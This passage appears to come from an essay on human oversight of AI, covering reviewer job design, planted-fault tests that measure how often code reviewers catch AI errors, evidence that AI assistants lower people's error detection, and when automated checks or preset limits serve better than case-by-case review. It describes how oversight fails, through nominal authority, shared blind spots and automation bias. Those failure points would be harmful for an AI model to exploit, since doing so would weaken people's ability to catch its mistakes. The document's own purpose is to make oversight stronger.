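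The main weakness of a log is that a rejected change never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have failed. A software company can test some rejected changes in an isolated copy of its system, but an employer can't test a job applicant it turned away, so its log will always be incomplete.

### A job that people can do well

A role could meet all these conditions and still be too dull for anyone to do properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers. Most began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient. Some felt bored, tired or useless.

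The participants then designed a better screen. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, to discourage users from marking everything again. All four added ways to group or sort the answers, for instance to find students who had narrowly failed or AI marks that were uncertain. One participant suggested reviewing the AI's marking policy instead of individual results.

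Faas and colleagues connect these ideas to SMART, a model of good work from organisational psychology. It holds that work should be stimulating, give people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. For a code reviewer, this might mean a mix of easy and difficult changes, updates on what happened after past rejections and time to discuss odd cases with colleagues.

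The participants were all between 20 and 32 and sketched their designs on paper, so nobody knows whether the designs would help people catch more errors. Some features might even lead them to miss more. A reviewer who starts with the AI's least confident answers may never reach its confident mistakes, and Faas and colleagues warn that the humanlike assistant some participants wanted could bias them.

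### Testing a reviewer with planted faults

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which might confirm that there is a stop button, with a test of whether the overseer detects errors and overrides them correctly. Software companies have reason to want the test. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate, before AI coding tools were common, for AI-assisted code and to 46 percent for code with no detected AI use.

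Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 AI-written code changes a quarter. A colleague from another team takes 50 changes that others have already verified and plants a fault in each, such as a missing permission check. The reviewer knows about the tests but not which changes contain planted faults. Software removes these faults before release, whatever the reviewer decides.

The reviewer catches 40 of the 50 faults, a detection rate of 80 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 67 to 89 percent. The company also has to count the good changes the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every fault. In this example, the reviewer rejects 5 percent of the good changes.

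If the company decided before the test that it needed a detection rate of 70 percent, it could respond as follows.

| Faults caught out of 50 | What the 95 percent interval shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 42 or more | Detection is above 70 percent | Keep the role as it is |
| 29 to 41 | Detection could be above or below 70 percent | Keep the role and plant more faults |
| 6 to 28 | Detection is below 70 percent | Retrain the reviewer, and narrow the role if the next result is no better |
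| 5 or fewer | The reviewer may be rejecting changes at random | Admit that the role is nominal |

A score of 40 is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the reviewer meets the target. A reviewer with a serious weakness could also score 40. If 15 of the faults concerned security, for example, a reviewer could reach that total by catching only five of them and all 35 others. The interval for the reviewer's catch rate on security faults would then be about 15 to 58 percent, and the company should give security changes to someone else until the reviewer has retrained and passed a new test.

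Even a reviewer with a perfect score can have only nominal authority. If managers release changes the reviewer rejects, the reviewer doesn't affect the outcome, and training won't help. The company then has to either give the reviewer the power to block a release or stop calling the review a safeguard.

The test is poor at detecting gradual decline. If the reviewer caught 35 faults the next quarter, chance could easily explain the difference. To detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent reliably, the company would need about 290 faults in each test, probably spread across several reviewers. As Gan and Gan note, planted faults measure only how well people detect the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

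Reviewers who use an AI assistant should take the test both with and without it. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers. People working alone caught 36.7 percent of its mistakes, while those with an AI assistant caught 20.6 percent. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the assistant helped people when the original answer was right. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that reviewers with the assistant caught fewer mistakes.

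### When a limit or a second machine does better

Sometimes the right response to a poor score is to remove the reviewer. Human review delays every change, and programmers may check their own work less carefully if they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes.

A second machine may also do the job better than a person. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of academic articles were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct. But they also cite a comparison of reviews of 119 medical articles, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Gan and Gan accept that if a second check is good enough, an organisation may not need any human reserve.

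The planted faults can help a company choose. Suppose a second program catches 45 of the 50 and the reviewer catches 40. If all 40 are among the program's 45, the reviewer adds nothing on these kinds of fault. If the reviewer catches four of the five that the program missed, the two together catch 49, and the reviewer may well be worth keeping.

A second AI may share the first one's blind spots, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that this can create false confidence. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, reduced this risk by repeating its calculations with a second program that used different methods and shared no code with the first. That wouldn't help if both programs started from the same mistaken instructions.

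There is also a strong case for having people set the limits within which a machine works rather than approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-off. People who approve every decision have the most control, but they tend to stop reviewing properly when there are too many. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results lets people oversee far more, but they learn late about harm to individuals. The record of the exchanges mostly supports limits when speed matters. Simple limits would have prevented almost all the damage at Knight and Citigroup.

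Limits suit work that is fast, frequent and easy to measure. Approving cases one by one makes more sense for rare decisions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a powerful AI model, where a few days' delay does little harm compared with a serious mistake.

People who set limits need many of the same safeguards as people who judge cases. Citigroup's traders kept changing a limit without approval, and staff in Hong Kong switched off the nickel market's price bands. A second person should therefore approve any loosening of a limit, and the log should record it. People who set limits should also spend some time judging cases, so they can tell when a limit no longer makes sense, as the market maker with the three-dollar rule could.
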